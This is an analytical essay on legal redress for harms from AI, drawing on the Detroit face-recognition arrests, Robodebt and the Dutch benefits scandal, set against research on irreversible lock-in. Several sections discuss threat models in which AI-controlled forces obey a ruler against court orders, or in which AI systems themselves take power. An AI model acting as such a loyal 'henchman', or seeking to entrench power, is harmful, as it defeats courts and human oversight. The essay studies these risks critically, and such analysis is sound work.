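# Legal redress for individual harms and the prevention of irreversible lock-in

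## Remedies after harm and safeguards before it

Legal redress is the process by which a wronged person gets a wrong recognised and put right, usually through a court and usually after the harm has happened. Lock-in, a term from research on catastrophic risk, is the point after which an important feature of the long-run future has far fewer likely outcomes than before. The two ideas come from separate literatures but both bear on the debate over how to protect people from misuse of artificial intelligence (AI). Civil liberties and human rights organisations mostly rely on redress. Some researchers on catastrophic risk reply that AI could let a government, a company or AI systems themselves hold power so firmly that no court could act against them, and these researchers want limits in place before that happens. Rights organisations have their own reasons to distrust limits imposed before anyone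 has done wrong.

### Two cases

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. They were looking for a man who had taken several watches from a shop in 2018. They had sent a blurry still from the shop's security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned Williams's expired driving licence photo as a possible match. According to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the case page of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, officers then put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop that day and had seen the theft only in the same footage. A detective applied for an arrest warrant and left out the facts that would have shown the magistrate how weak both identifications were.

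Williams at first wanted an apology and a change of policy. When he got neither, he sued the detective, the city and the police chief in April 2021, and the case took more than three years to settle, as Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) recounts. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). It also accepted new rules, which the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out. Police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The city must train its officers in the technology's risks and audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce these terms for four years. Williams did not get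 what he wanted most, which was for the police to stop using the technology.

The other case is hypothetical. Suppose a head of state has replaced soldiers and armed police with AI-controlled drones and robots that obey his orders even when they are illegal. They detain an opposition politician, and her lawyers go to court. The judges, who are still independent, hear both sides and order her release, but the robots keep her locked up. The court could hold the head of state in contempt, but the only forces able to arrest him are the ones detaining her.

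The army in this story comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. Forethought observes that even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all of their work and obeyed one person would remove that dependence. In one of the study's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots amid tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody settles whether they should follow his orders or the law when the two conflict. Forethought does not think this would happen by default. It expects heavy pressure to make military AI follow the law, and it wrote in April 2025 that the danger required AI far more advanced than any that existed then. Unlike the Detroit case, which went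 to court, this scenario is a projection from trends that may or may not continue.

Both claimants have good legal cases, but Williams also had a city full of people who obey court orders, partly because they can lose their jobs or their liberty for defying a judge. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, build on this point with a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy commando unit to kill a political rival. The commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president would be immune from prosecution, and the threat of prison gives them a reason to. AI systems trained only for loyalty, which O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call "AI henchmen", have no fear of prison.

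### The legal vocabulary

A *right* is a claim that the law protects. Williams's case concerns the right under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution to be free from unreasonable searches and seizures, which include arrests. A *remedy* is what a court or other body orders once it finds a violation, such as compensation, release, correction or an order to stop. A person can have a right without yet having a remedy. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", in a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed for cheque fraud after a face match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, a doctrine that shields officials from damages unless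 they broke clearly established law. The ruling strongly affirms the right, but Osorio has no remedy yet and can only continue his suit to seek one.

The case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, shows the range of remedies. Police arrested him in August 2024 on an accusation of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, in a city he says he had never visited. The prosecutor dropped the charges and the authorities wiped the record of his arrest, which is a remedy of correction. By then, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), he had borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to post bond, and had lost income during months of prosecution. His mugshot is still online. He is now seeking damages, meaning money for harm already done, and an injunction that would change police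 policy, according to ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026).

An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges use it mostly where money could not make up for the harm. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, gives the example of an order that stops a developer from tearing down a historic landmark. According to FindLaw's legal dictionary, an injunction is meant to prevent a future harmful act rather than to compensate for a past one, and a defendant who violates it faces penalties for contempt of court. Somebody has to carry out those penalties too, which is important in the imaginary case.

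*Due process* means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision before the state takes away liberty, property or a legal entitlement. The state may still imprison or fine people, but these steps are meant to keep it from doing so by mistake or without justification, as Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil* explains. *Due Process, Free Expression, and the Administrative State* calls an impartial decision-maker by far the most important requirement, because a biased judge can go through every other step and ignore what it turns up.

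These safeguards fit arrests poorly, because a suspect gets no notice and no say beforehand, and the judge who signs the warrant sees only what the police choose to show. *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested* (Torpey, 2026) describes a proposed amended complaint in which Dillon's lawyers allege that officers ran other searches and that the judge learned of none of them. Some of the face-recognition results contradicted the match, they say, and a licence-plate search found no trace of his vehicles. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the judge's impartiality did not protect Dillon, because the judge saw only part of the evidence.

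*Standing* is the requirement that a person who sues show a sufficient injury or interest of their own. US federal courts generally require an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would repair. Critics say judges loosen or tighten these requirements depending on whether they want to hear the case, and some Supreme Court justices have admitted this. Williams met the requirements easily. A citizen who sued today over what a future robot police force might do would almost certainly fail, because they could only offer a prediction of harm.

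Lawyers call action after harm has occurred *ex post* and action before it *ex ante*. Damages are ex post, but injunctions are harder to classify. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, count them among the ex ante tools that keep governments within the law, along with oaths of office, careful hiring and the requirement that several independent bodies agree before the state acts. Yet a court normally issues an injunction only after someone with standing has brought a complaint. Whether the Detroit rules count as ex post or ex ante depends on whose harm is considered, since they came four years too late for Williams but in time for people the software might misidentify later.

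A *structural safeguard* is a standing limit on who may hold or use a power. It applies whether or not anyone has yet abused that power, and it needs no plaintiff. Forethought proposes one for the military, a rule that no single person may direct enough AI systems to stage a coup. The city councils of Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco adopted another by banning police use of face recognition. Commenting on the Williams settlement, the ACLU lawyer Nathan Freed Wessler called such bans the most effective way to avoid abuses and recommended Detroit's rules to places whose lawmakers had not acted. So the ACLU would rather have had a ban in Detroit, and it sued because the city had not adopted one.

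### Two groups and their starting points

Rights organisations grew out of abuses by states. The American Civil Liberties Union was founded in 1920, just after the Palmer Raids, in which federal agents rounded up thousands of suspected radicals, many without warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties in digital technology, began in 1990 and soon backed a suit against the US Secret Service for seizing a games publisher's computers. The founding text of the wider human rights movement, the Universal Declaration of 1948, dates from the aftermath of the Second World War. These organisations learned to find a person whom an official had wronged, bring the case, and use the judgment to bind later officials. They also lobby and campaign, but their work centres on clients with grievances.

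When governments began discussing AI as a threat to human existence in 2023, some on this side felt left out. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research and advocacy body, did not dismiss the threat, but it complained in *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* (2023) that governments and companies were drawing up plans full of "ethics" and "values" while making little use of existing human rights standards.

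Researchers on catastrophic risk start with outcomes that nobody could undo and work back to what might cause them. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks a takeover of decision-making by a handful of people among the world's most pressing problems, mainly because the harm could last. If machines did all the economic and military work, people could not resist by withholding their labour or threatening force, and a government run by AI might preserve a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. The profile says that governments, courts and civil society do much of the work against milder concentrations of power, but that only a few dozen people work on the extreme version. It calls its economic routes to such an outcome "quite speculative" and says that nobody yet knows which countermeasures work.

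The two groups fear many of the same things. Forethought warns that loyal AI in government would make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents in the tax office that pick political enemies for audit and leave no record of the choice. EFF wants privacy law that covers all corporate data collection and closes the loophole through which agencies get personal data from brokers. It also opposes giving today's largest AI companies the power to shut out competitors. Both groups' fears fit the two kinds of actor that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) says might turn AI law enforcement to their own ends, namely the companies that build the systems and authoritarian governments.

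Legal redress and lock-in prevention focus on different culprits. The defendants in rights cases are police departments, sheriffs and companies that already hold people's data. Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours adds the AI systems themselves, and ranks a takeover by AI above one by people.

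The disagreement over evidence is deeper. EFF prefers to start with existing tools, such as privacy lawsuits, public pressure and transparency measures, and wants any new rule to fit the actual problem. Even when the ACLU calls for an outright ban, it cites harms it can count, including three known wrongful arrests in Detroit by the time of the Williams settlement and fifteen people known to have been wrongfully arrested across the United States by June 2026. Standing rules reinforce this habit because a litigator needs an injured client to bring a case. New lawsuits add to the record. In September 2026 Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million after she was accused of bank thefts in a state she says she had never visited. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*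 (2026) reports that she spent about six months in detention, part of it while Tennessee resolved an unrelated probation matter.

No one can compile such a record for a coup by robot soldiers. Forethought argues that safeguards must be ready by the time AI can meaningfully assist a coup, and that the first clear proof of the danger might be a successful coup. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. It would support precautions against any disaster described vividly enough, so its strength depends heavily on how probable the disaster is.

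Some preventive measures require trusting someone with new power. A ban on police face recognition does not, since it only takes a tool away from the state. But much of what Forethought recommends would give governments more authority, by having them require safeguards of AI developers and oversee the leading projects more closely. It would also constrain governments, for instance by making them buy military AI from several suppliers. 80,000 Hours concedes that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. An organisation that has spent a century suing officials would take that concession seriously.

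Some authors support safeguards in some cases and remedies in others. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want the state to prove that its AI agents will obey the law before it gives them coercive powers such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment. For now, they are content to rely on lawsuits and ordinary law enforcement for private users of AI.

The dispute raises three questions. Can entrenchment (making a rule or a hold on power harder to change than it would otherwise be) disable legal remedies, or does it only make them slower and more expensive? If it can disable them, how likely and how lasting must that danger be to justify acting before any wrong occurs? And what risks does preventive action create, given that someone must hold the power to take it?

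## How legal redress works and how often it reaches people harmed by AI

### The right to an effective remedy

International law treats a remedy as a right in itself. Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds more than 170 states, obliges governments to provide an effective remedy for violations of the rights it lists, including violations by officials on duty. A competent authority must decide the claim, and the state must enforce the decision. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people the right to an effective remedy "before a national authority". This can be a body other than a court, but it must be able to examine the substance of the complaint and grant relief.

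The US Constitution has no such clause, so American lawyers cite *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, and the next administration refused to hand over his commission. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that Marbury had a right to it and that a government of laws must provide a remedy when someone violates a legal right. But the Supreme Court held that it could not order one because the statute that let Marbury bring his case straight to that court was unconstitutional, and Marbury never took up the post.

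### The six links of a claim

To benefit from the right to a remedy, a person has to learn of the harm, have standing, find a court that can hear the case, obtain the evidence, win a judgment and get it enforced. A claim that fails at any of these steps usually fails altogether. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, only about 26% of claims would complete all six.

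Many people never learn that software played a part in what happened to them. Robert Williams found out when he held the shop's blurry still next to his face and a Detroit detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. People turned down by a benefits office or an employer may see only the refusal. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) compared AI governance in 135 countries and found that only 18% require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use.

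Standing is hardest to show for future harm. In 1976 Los Angeles police stopped Adolph Lyons over a faulty tail light and choked him until he passed out. He sued for damages and for an injunction against chokeholds on people who posed no serious threat. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983) the Supreme Court left the damages claim in place but ruled 5–4 that he lacked standing to seek the injunction, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in dissent that sixteen people had died after police chokeholds in the city since 1975. On the majority's reasoning, almost nobody could ask a federal court to stop the practice, since nobody knows in advance that the police will choke them. Robert Dillon, who wants an injunction to change police policy in Florida, will probably face the same objection.

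Secrecy makes it even harder to sue before a harm occurs. *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) concerned a 2008 law that lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups argued that their calls with contacts overseas would probably be intercepted, and said they were already paying to fly to meet people in person. The Supreme Court, again by five to four, required an injury that was "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was listening, because the government kept its targets secret, and the majority held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they only feared. The majority also noted that prosecutors who used such material in court had to tell the defendant, who could then challenge the law. Prosecutors had not been doing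 so, and they changed their practice only later that year, after Edward Snowden's leaks. European courts have sometimes let people challenge secret surveillance without proof that it affected them. An American who wanted to stop a government's AI system before it did any damage would have to meet the standing requirements in both *Lyons* and *Clapper*.

Even claimants with standing may be unable to sue. In the United States, Section 1983, a statute from 1871, allows suits against state and local officials, and Williams used it. Congress has passed no equivalent for federal officials, and since *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court has left almost no room for new kinds of damages claims against them. Judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity for their work on a case, and presidents have absolute immunity from damages for their official acts. Companies often keep customers out of court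 by putting arbitration clauses in their terms of service. Differences between countries are another obstacle. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital rights group, notes that the same AI system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another, and that companies exploit the difference. It adds that the communities AI harms most often have the least access to remedies.

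People harmed by AI must also prove what caused the harm, which is difficult when a product combines one company's model with a second company's data and a third's software. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that investigators cannot reliably trace a bad result to its cause in such a supply chain, because one system's output becomes another's input and several different sources could have produced the same output. Each firm can then blame another. Government use of AI raises a related problem. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that nobody can properly review or contest official action that they cannot understand or attribute to anyone. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Caputo also thinks AI could help by letting courts and the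 public query enormous official records cheaply, provided agencies keep a file on each system's purpose, testing and changes.

A government can also withhold the evidence. Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen, sued a former director of the CIA and others over his secret detention and abuse in Afghanistan in 2004, after the agency had mistaken him for a terrorism suspect. A US appeals court rejected the case in 2007 because litigating it would have exposed state secrets, and did not decide whether his account was true. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights heard his claim against Macedonia, which had handed him to the CIA. The court found his account proven and awarded him €60,000.

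When a case comes to judgment, qualified immunity favours officials who use a technology early, because the law on it is seldom clearly established yet. The last step, enforcement, usually works in countries with working courts, because a losing party who does not pay can expect bailiffs or a contempt hearing. It fails when the defendant is *judgment-proof* (unable to pay or impossible to compel to pay) or when a government defies the court.

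### What a claim does besides compensate

A lawsuit lets the claimant demand documents and question witnesses under oath, so it can bring out facts that officials would rather not disclose. Dillon alleged in his lawsuit that officers in his case had run other searches and withheld them from the judge. A ruling also sets a precedent for later cases, and the prospect of damages gives other organisations a reason to be careful, although $300,000 is a small sum for a city the size of Detroit.

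Williams's case ended in a settlement rather than a ruling, so it set no precedent. The settlement binds only Detroit, and the court can enforce it for only four years. But it contains police rules that a judge might have had no power to impose after *Lyons*, because Williams would have struggled to prove that the police were about to arrest him by mistake again. He did not have to prove this because the city agreed to the rules. The audit of past warrant cases may also reach people who never knew that a face-recognition search had led to their arrest, and give them the first fact they would need for a claim.

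Redress can also give victims the answer they are owed. Williams, for example, asked for an apology before he asked for money. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky describe the law of private wrongs as a system of "civil recourse", which gives an injured person the power to call the wrongdoer to account. On this view, even a large fine from a regulator does not fully redress the wrong, because the victim has no part in it.

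### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but it is among the best-documented cases of an automated system harming people on a large scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. Entitlement depends on what someone earned in each fortnight, so the method failed for anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the other half. Averaging assigned her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. She then had to explain the discrepancy. If she could not, the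 government recovered the supposed debt from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account.

*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the final settlement, reports that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year left out the warning and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

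People won cases at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions and rejected income averaging many times. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and most were unpublished. Officials didn't change the scheme, and they didn't appeal, which could have produced a court ruling for everyone. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government cancelled her debt and the court never ruled on the scheme. A second challenger, Deanna Amato, continued her case, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

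A class action began the same month. The Conversation dates the first settlement to November 2020, when the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest. The claimants' lawyers had not yet seen many of the most important documents. In August 2022 a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, and only through it did the documents come out. They supported a much more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires claimants to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Two members of the class action asked to reopen the settlement, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sum.

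Compensation makes up A$475 million of this, and A$35 million of that goes to the company that financed the litigation. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that about 125,000 claimants have registered. They can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 or A$1,000, depending on what happened to their debt, or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric injury. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments will start in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

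Some people died after receiving a Robodebt. Those close to them can claim under the new settlement if the debt contributed materially to the death and they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the victims' suffering.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the courts contributed to the harm. From 2005 the tax authority paid parents a benefit towards childcare, and it pursued suspected fraud aggressively. A parent who had missed a small contribution or made a mistake on a form could have to pay back the whole benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. A risk-scoring algorithm helped choose which applications officials checked, and Amnesty International documented in 2021 that the algorithm had treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk.

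Parents went to court and often lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required the tax authority to reclaim everything. It reversed this position in October 2019 and later apologised. As in Australia, the state had received an internal legal warning. In a 2017 memo, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that the authority had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensation.

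The government offered at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. It has recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. The low standard of proof was meant to spare people another fight with officials, but it also led to mistaken payments. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that at least 20,000 of these parents were not victims. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and the mistaken payments delayed help for people whom the state had wronged.

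Officials have finished nearly all the initial assessments, according to the progress letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Claims for further losses, such as damage to health, are slower. Parents can list their losses on a government website and may have an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to a foundation that uses it to work out the damages. The foundation takes about three times as long, yet four in five parents choose it, which suggests that many want to be heard as well as paid. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation completes about 300 cases a month and would need to complete at least 675 to meet the government's target of the end of 2027. By October, the government was expected to miss that target, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete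 actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). Palmen opposes an extension, partly because parents can hold the state to its legal deadlines and are claiming penalty payments when it misses them.

The authorities placed more than 2,000 children of affected parents in care, according to Statistics Netherlands. When it compared these families with similar ones, it did not find that the scandal had made such placements more likely, so nobody can say how many of the children would otherwise have stayed at home. The government had promised to review every file, which might have helped to answer that, but it will not do so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, have only recently come home from a foster family, and while money can pay for therapy or a bigger house, it cannot restore the years the family spent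 apart.

### How often a remedy follows

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal became famous, and famous cases attract inquiries and lawyers. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examines a broader set of cases, tracing what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. The researchers reviewed 200 incidents by hand to draw up a list of responses, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for those responses in all 1,060.

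| What followed the incident | Share of 1,060 incidents |
|---|---|
| A public statement by those responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| A lawsuit or other legal action | 17% |
| Any form of remedy | 15% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Withdrawal of the product or feature | 4% |

The 15% probably overstates how often people harmed by AI get redress, because Xiao and colleagues count fines, criminal charges and dismissals as remedies, and these may do nothing for the person harmed. Compensation, recorded in 65 incidents, is closer to what most people mean by a remedy. The 15% excludes withdrawal, which they class as a reform.

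These figures don't measure how often legal claims succeed, because some of the incidents probably broke no law and many of the lawsuits were unresolved when the study ended. Confidential settlements don't appear in the news, so the true rate of compensation for these incidents may be higher. Harms that nobody reported are also missing, and their victims probably did worse. The model's judgments about responses matched those of human coders 87% of the time, which is reliable enough for common responses but less so for rare ones. If it wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 recorded cases of compensation would be errors. The general pattern that companies often issue statements after an AI incident but seldom pay anyone is more certain than any single figure.

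Adams and colleagues assessed 135 countries in an index, using evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They found that 43% had a law or policy on redress for harm from AI, and 24% had a government initiative on it. Both of the Northern American countries in the index had one, but only one of the eight in the Caribbean did. Europe reached 78%, partly because the index credits EU members with EU-wide laws. Only 28 countries had independent oversight bodies. The index counts non-binding policies along with laws, so 43% overstates the share of countries that give people rights they could enforce. It also provides little information about ordinary courts, which may hear a claim about AI under general law even where no policy mentions the technology.

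### The new liability rules in Europe

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Claimants would then not have had to explain how the software worked internally. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and did so later that year. The EU AI Act mainly regulates systems before they cause harm and does not create a right to damages.

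The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It replaces rules from 1985 and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. A claimant must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but need not show that anyone was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

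This is a real gain for people injured by a faulty medical device or self-driving car, but it would do little for the people described in this section. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss on their own. People can use it only against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so someone in Williams's position could not use it against the police, and a parent who received an unlawful demand from the tax authority could not use it to get the money back.

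### Whether redress is weak because nobody has built it

Rights advocates see the failures in this record as problems to fix. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* argues that AI governance has concentrated on preventing harm and must also give people effective ways to challenge and correct the harm that still occurs. Adams and colleagues also want public registers of government AI, stronger oversight bodies and accessible ways to contest decisions.

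Robodebt is good evidence for this view. The claimants' second settlement gave them more than four times as much compensation as the first. The main change between the two was that their lawyers could now read the government's documents. Better disclosure at the start might have saved the claimants five years. Most of the other obstacles to redress also have known fixes. One is a duty to tell people when software has helped decide their case. Another is the class action, which spreads the cost of suing over many small claims.

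Public regulators can act for people who cannot sue, and Xiao and colleagues found that cases brought by regulators led to concrete consequences far more often than private cases. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. But a regulator's independence depends on the law. Caputo recounts that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, was about the Federal Trade Commission.

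The Dutch case fits the advocates' reading less well. Parents there could appeal to the courts, but for years the highest court agreed with the tax authority. More procedure would not have helped them much while judges read the law that way. The compensation scheme also faced a trade-off that no design can fully avoid, because requiring proof makes victims wait, while waiving it means accepting claims from thousands of people who are not victims. Even excellent redress comes after the harm, which is too late for those who died.

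The advocates are right about much of what went wrong in these cases, and the reforms they propose would help many people, but those reforms require a government willing to make them. Australia got its royal commission because voters replaced the government in May 2022 and the new one wanted an inquiry. If the old government could have stayed in power regardless of the vote, probably nothing more would have followed the 2021 settlement.

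## What makes a harm or an arrangement of power irreversible

### Four meanings of the word

Rights lawyers and researchers on catastrophic risk both warn of irreversible harm, but the phrase covers four different things. A person can suffer a loss that money cannot repair. Lawmakers can make a rule hard for their successors to change. A group in power can use that power to make its removal less and less likely. And the long-run future can settle into a course that will probably last indefinitely.

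The deaths linked to Robodebt are *irreparable harms*. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018) uses the term for losses that nobody can undo, or for which the available remedies are inadequate. Irreparable harm is common under governments that voters can remove and courts can overrule, so it does not show that a country's institutions are beyond repair.

A rule that is hard to change is *entrenched*. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish entrenchment from mere survival. Laws against homicide have lasted because nearly everyone still wants them, so they are not entrenched. Politicians can also entrench a policy without changing the rules on voting or legislation. Congress could repeal Social Security, the US public pension, by an ordinary vote, but Franklin Roosevelt designed it so that "no damn politician can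 ever scrap" it, and the people who benefit have defended it ever since. Public-sector unions in Wisconsin generally helped Democrats campaign, and in 2011 the state's Republicans cut those unions' bargaining rights but exempted the ones that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs call such methods functional entrenchment and argue that courts watch for changes to formal rules, such as a poll tax, but mostly ignore functional methods that achieve the same result. A federal appeals court upheld the Wisconsin law in 2013.

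Companies can also make an alternative less effective without banning it. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Google redesigned the interface for extensions in its Chrome browser. Volunteers maintained the filter lists that ad blockers used, but after the redesign Chrome could no longer run the full lists.

A hold on power *reinforces itself* when its holders use it to weaken whoever might take it away. In the decades after the American Civil War, Southern Democrats used force, fraud, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop nearly all black citizens from voting. This helped them win elections, and holding office let them keep the poll taxes. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, worry about an AI-enabled version in which a small group disempowers most people and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the result. The mechanisms they list include a lead in AI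 that keeps widening, a society that cannot function without systems the group controls, and rulers who no longer need human supporters.

*Lock-in* is the broadest of the four and the hardest to define. Social scientists use the word for any choice that becomes difficult to reverse once people have invested in it and formed routines around it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) follows this usage and suggests that decisions about whether to publish AI models are already shaping how the industry will develop. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the word for a feature of the world, typically a negative one, that stays stable for centuries or longer.

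### The argument of *AGI and Lock-in*

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of humanity's long-run future as locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. If that observer gave ten systems of government an equal chance of prevailing in the long run, and twenty years later gave one of them 95%, the system of government would have become locked in during those twenty years.

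The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it requires saying who is unable to make the change. An AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it and still never do so. Their own definition covers events that involve no tyrant, such as human extinction. They admit that its weakness is that it does not distinguish a ruler who rashly fixes his current opinions forever from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but would still listen to arguments. This difference matters for legal redress because only the thoughtful society would give someone with a grievance a hearing.

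They then make three claims about what would be possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

The first is that people could preserve detailed values for millions of years without losing information. A computer can store several copies of the same data and trust the majority. If each copy had a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and the errors were independent, a majority of three copies would be wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. A meteor would destroy every copy in a building, so the copies would have to be far apart. Even perfectly stored values can be hard to apply to a new situation, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never saw. The proposed solution is to store whole minds, either AI systems that have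 studied the values in depth or digital copies of human brains, and consult them about new questions. This assumes that such minds would mostly give clear answers.

The next claim is that an institution run by AI could carry out those values faithfully. This assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, and that those goals don't drift as the systems learn. Finnveden and colleagues think a stable institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and the institution could use slow and expensive checks if it was powerful enough to ban faster rivals. It could regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned more. An extremely cautious institution could halt philosophy and technological progress so that nothing new challenged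 its values. They are less sure of this claim than of the other two because they cannot rule out every source of drift.

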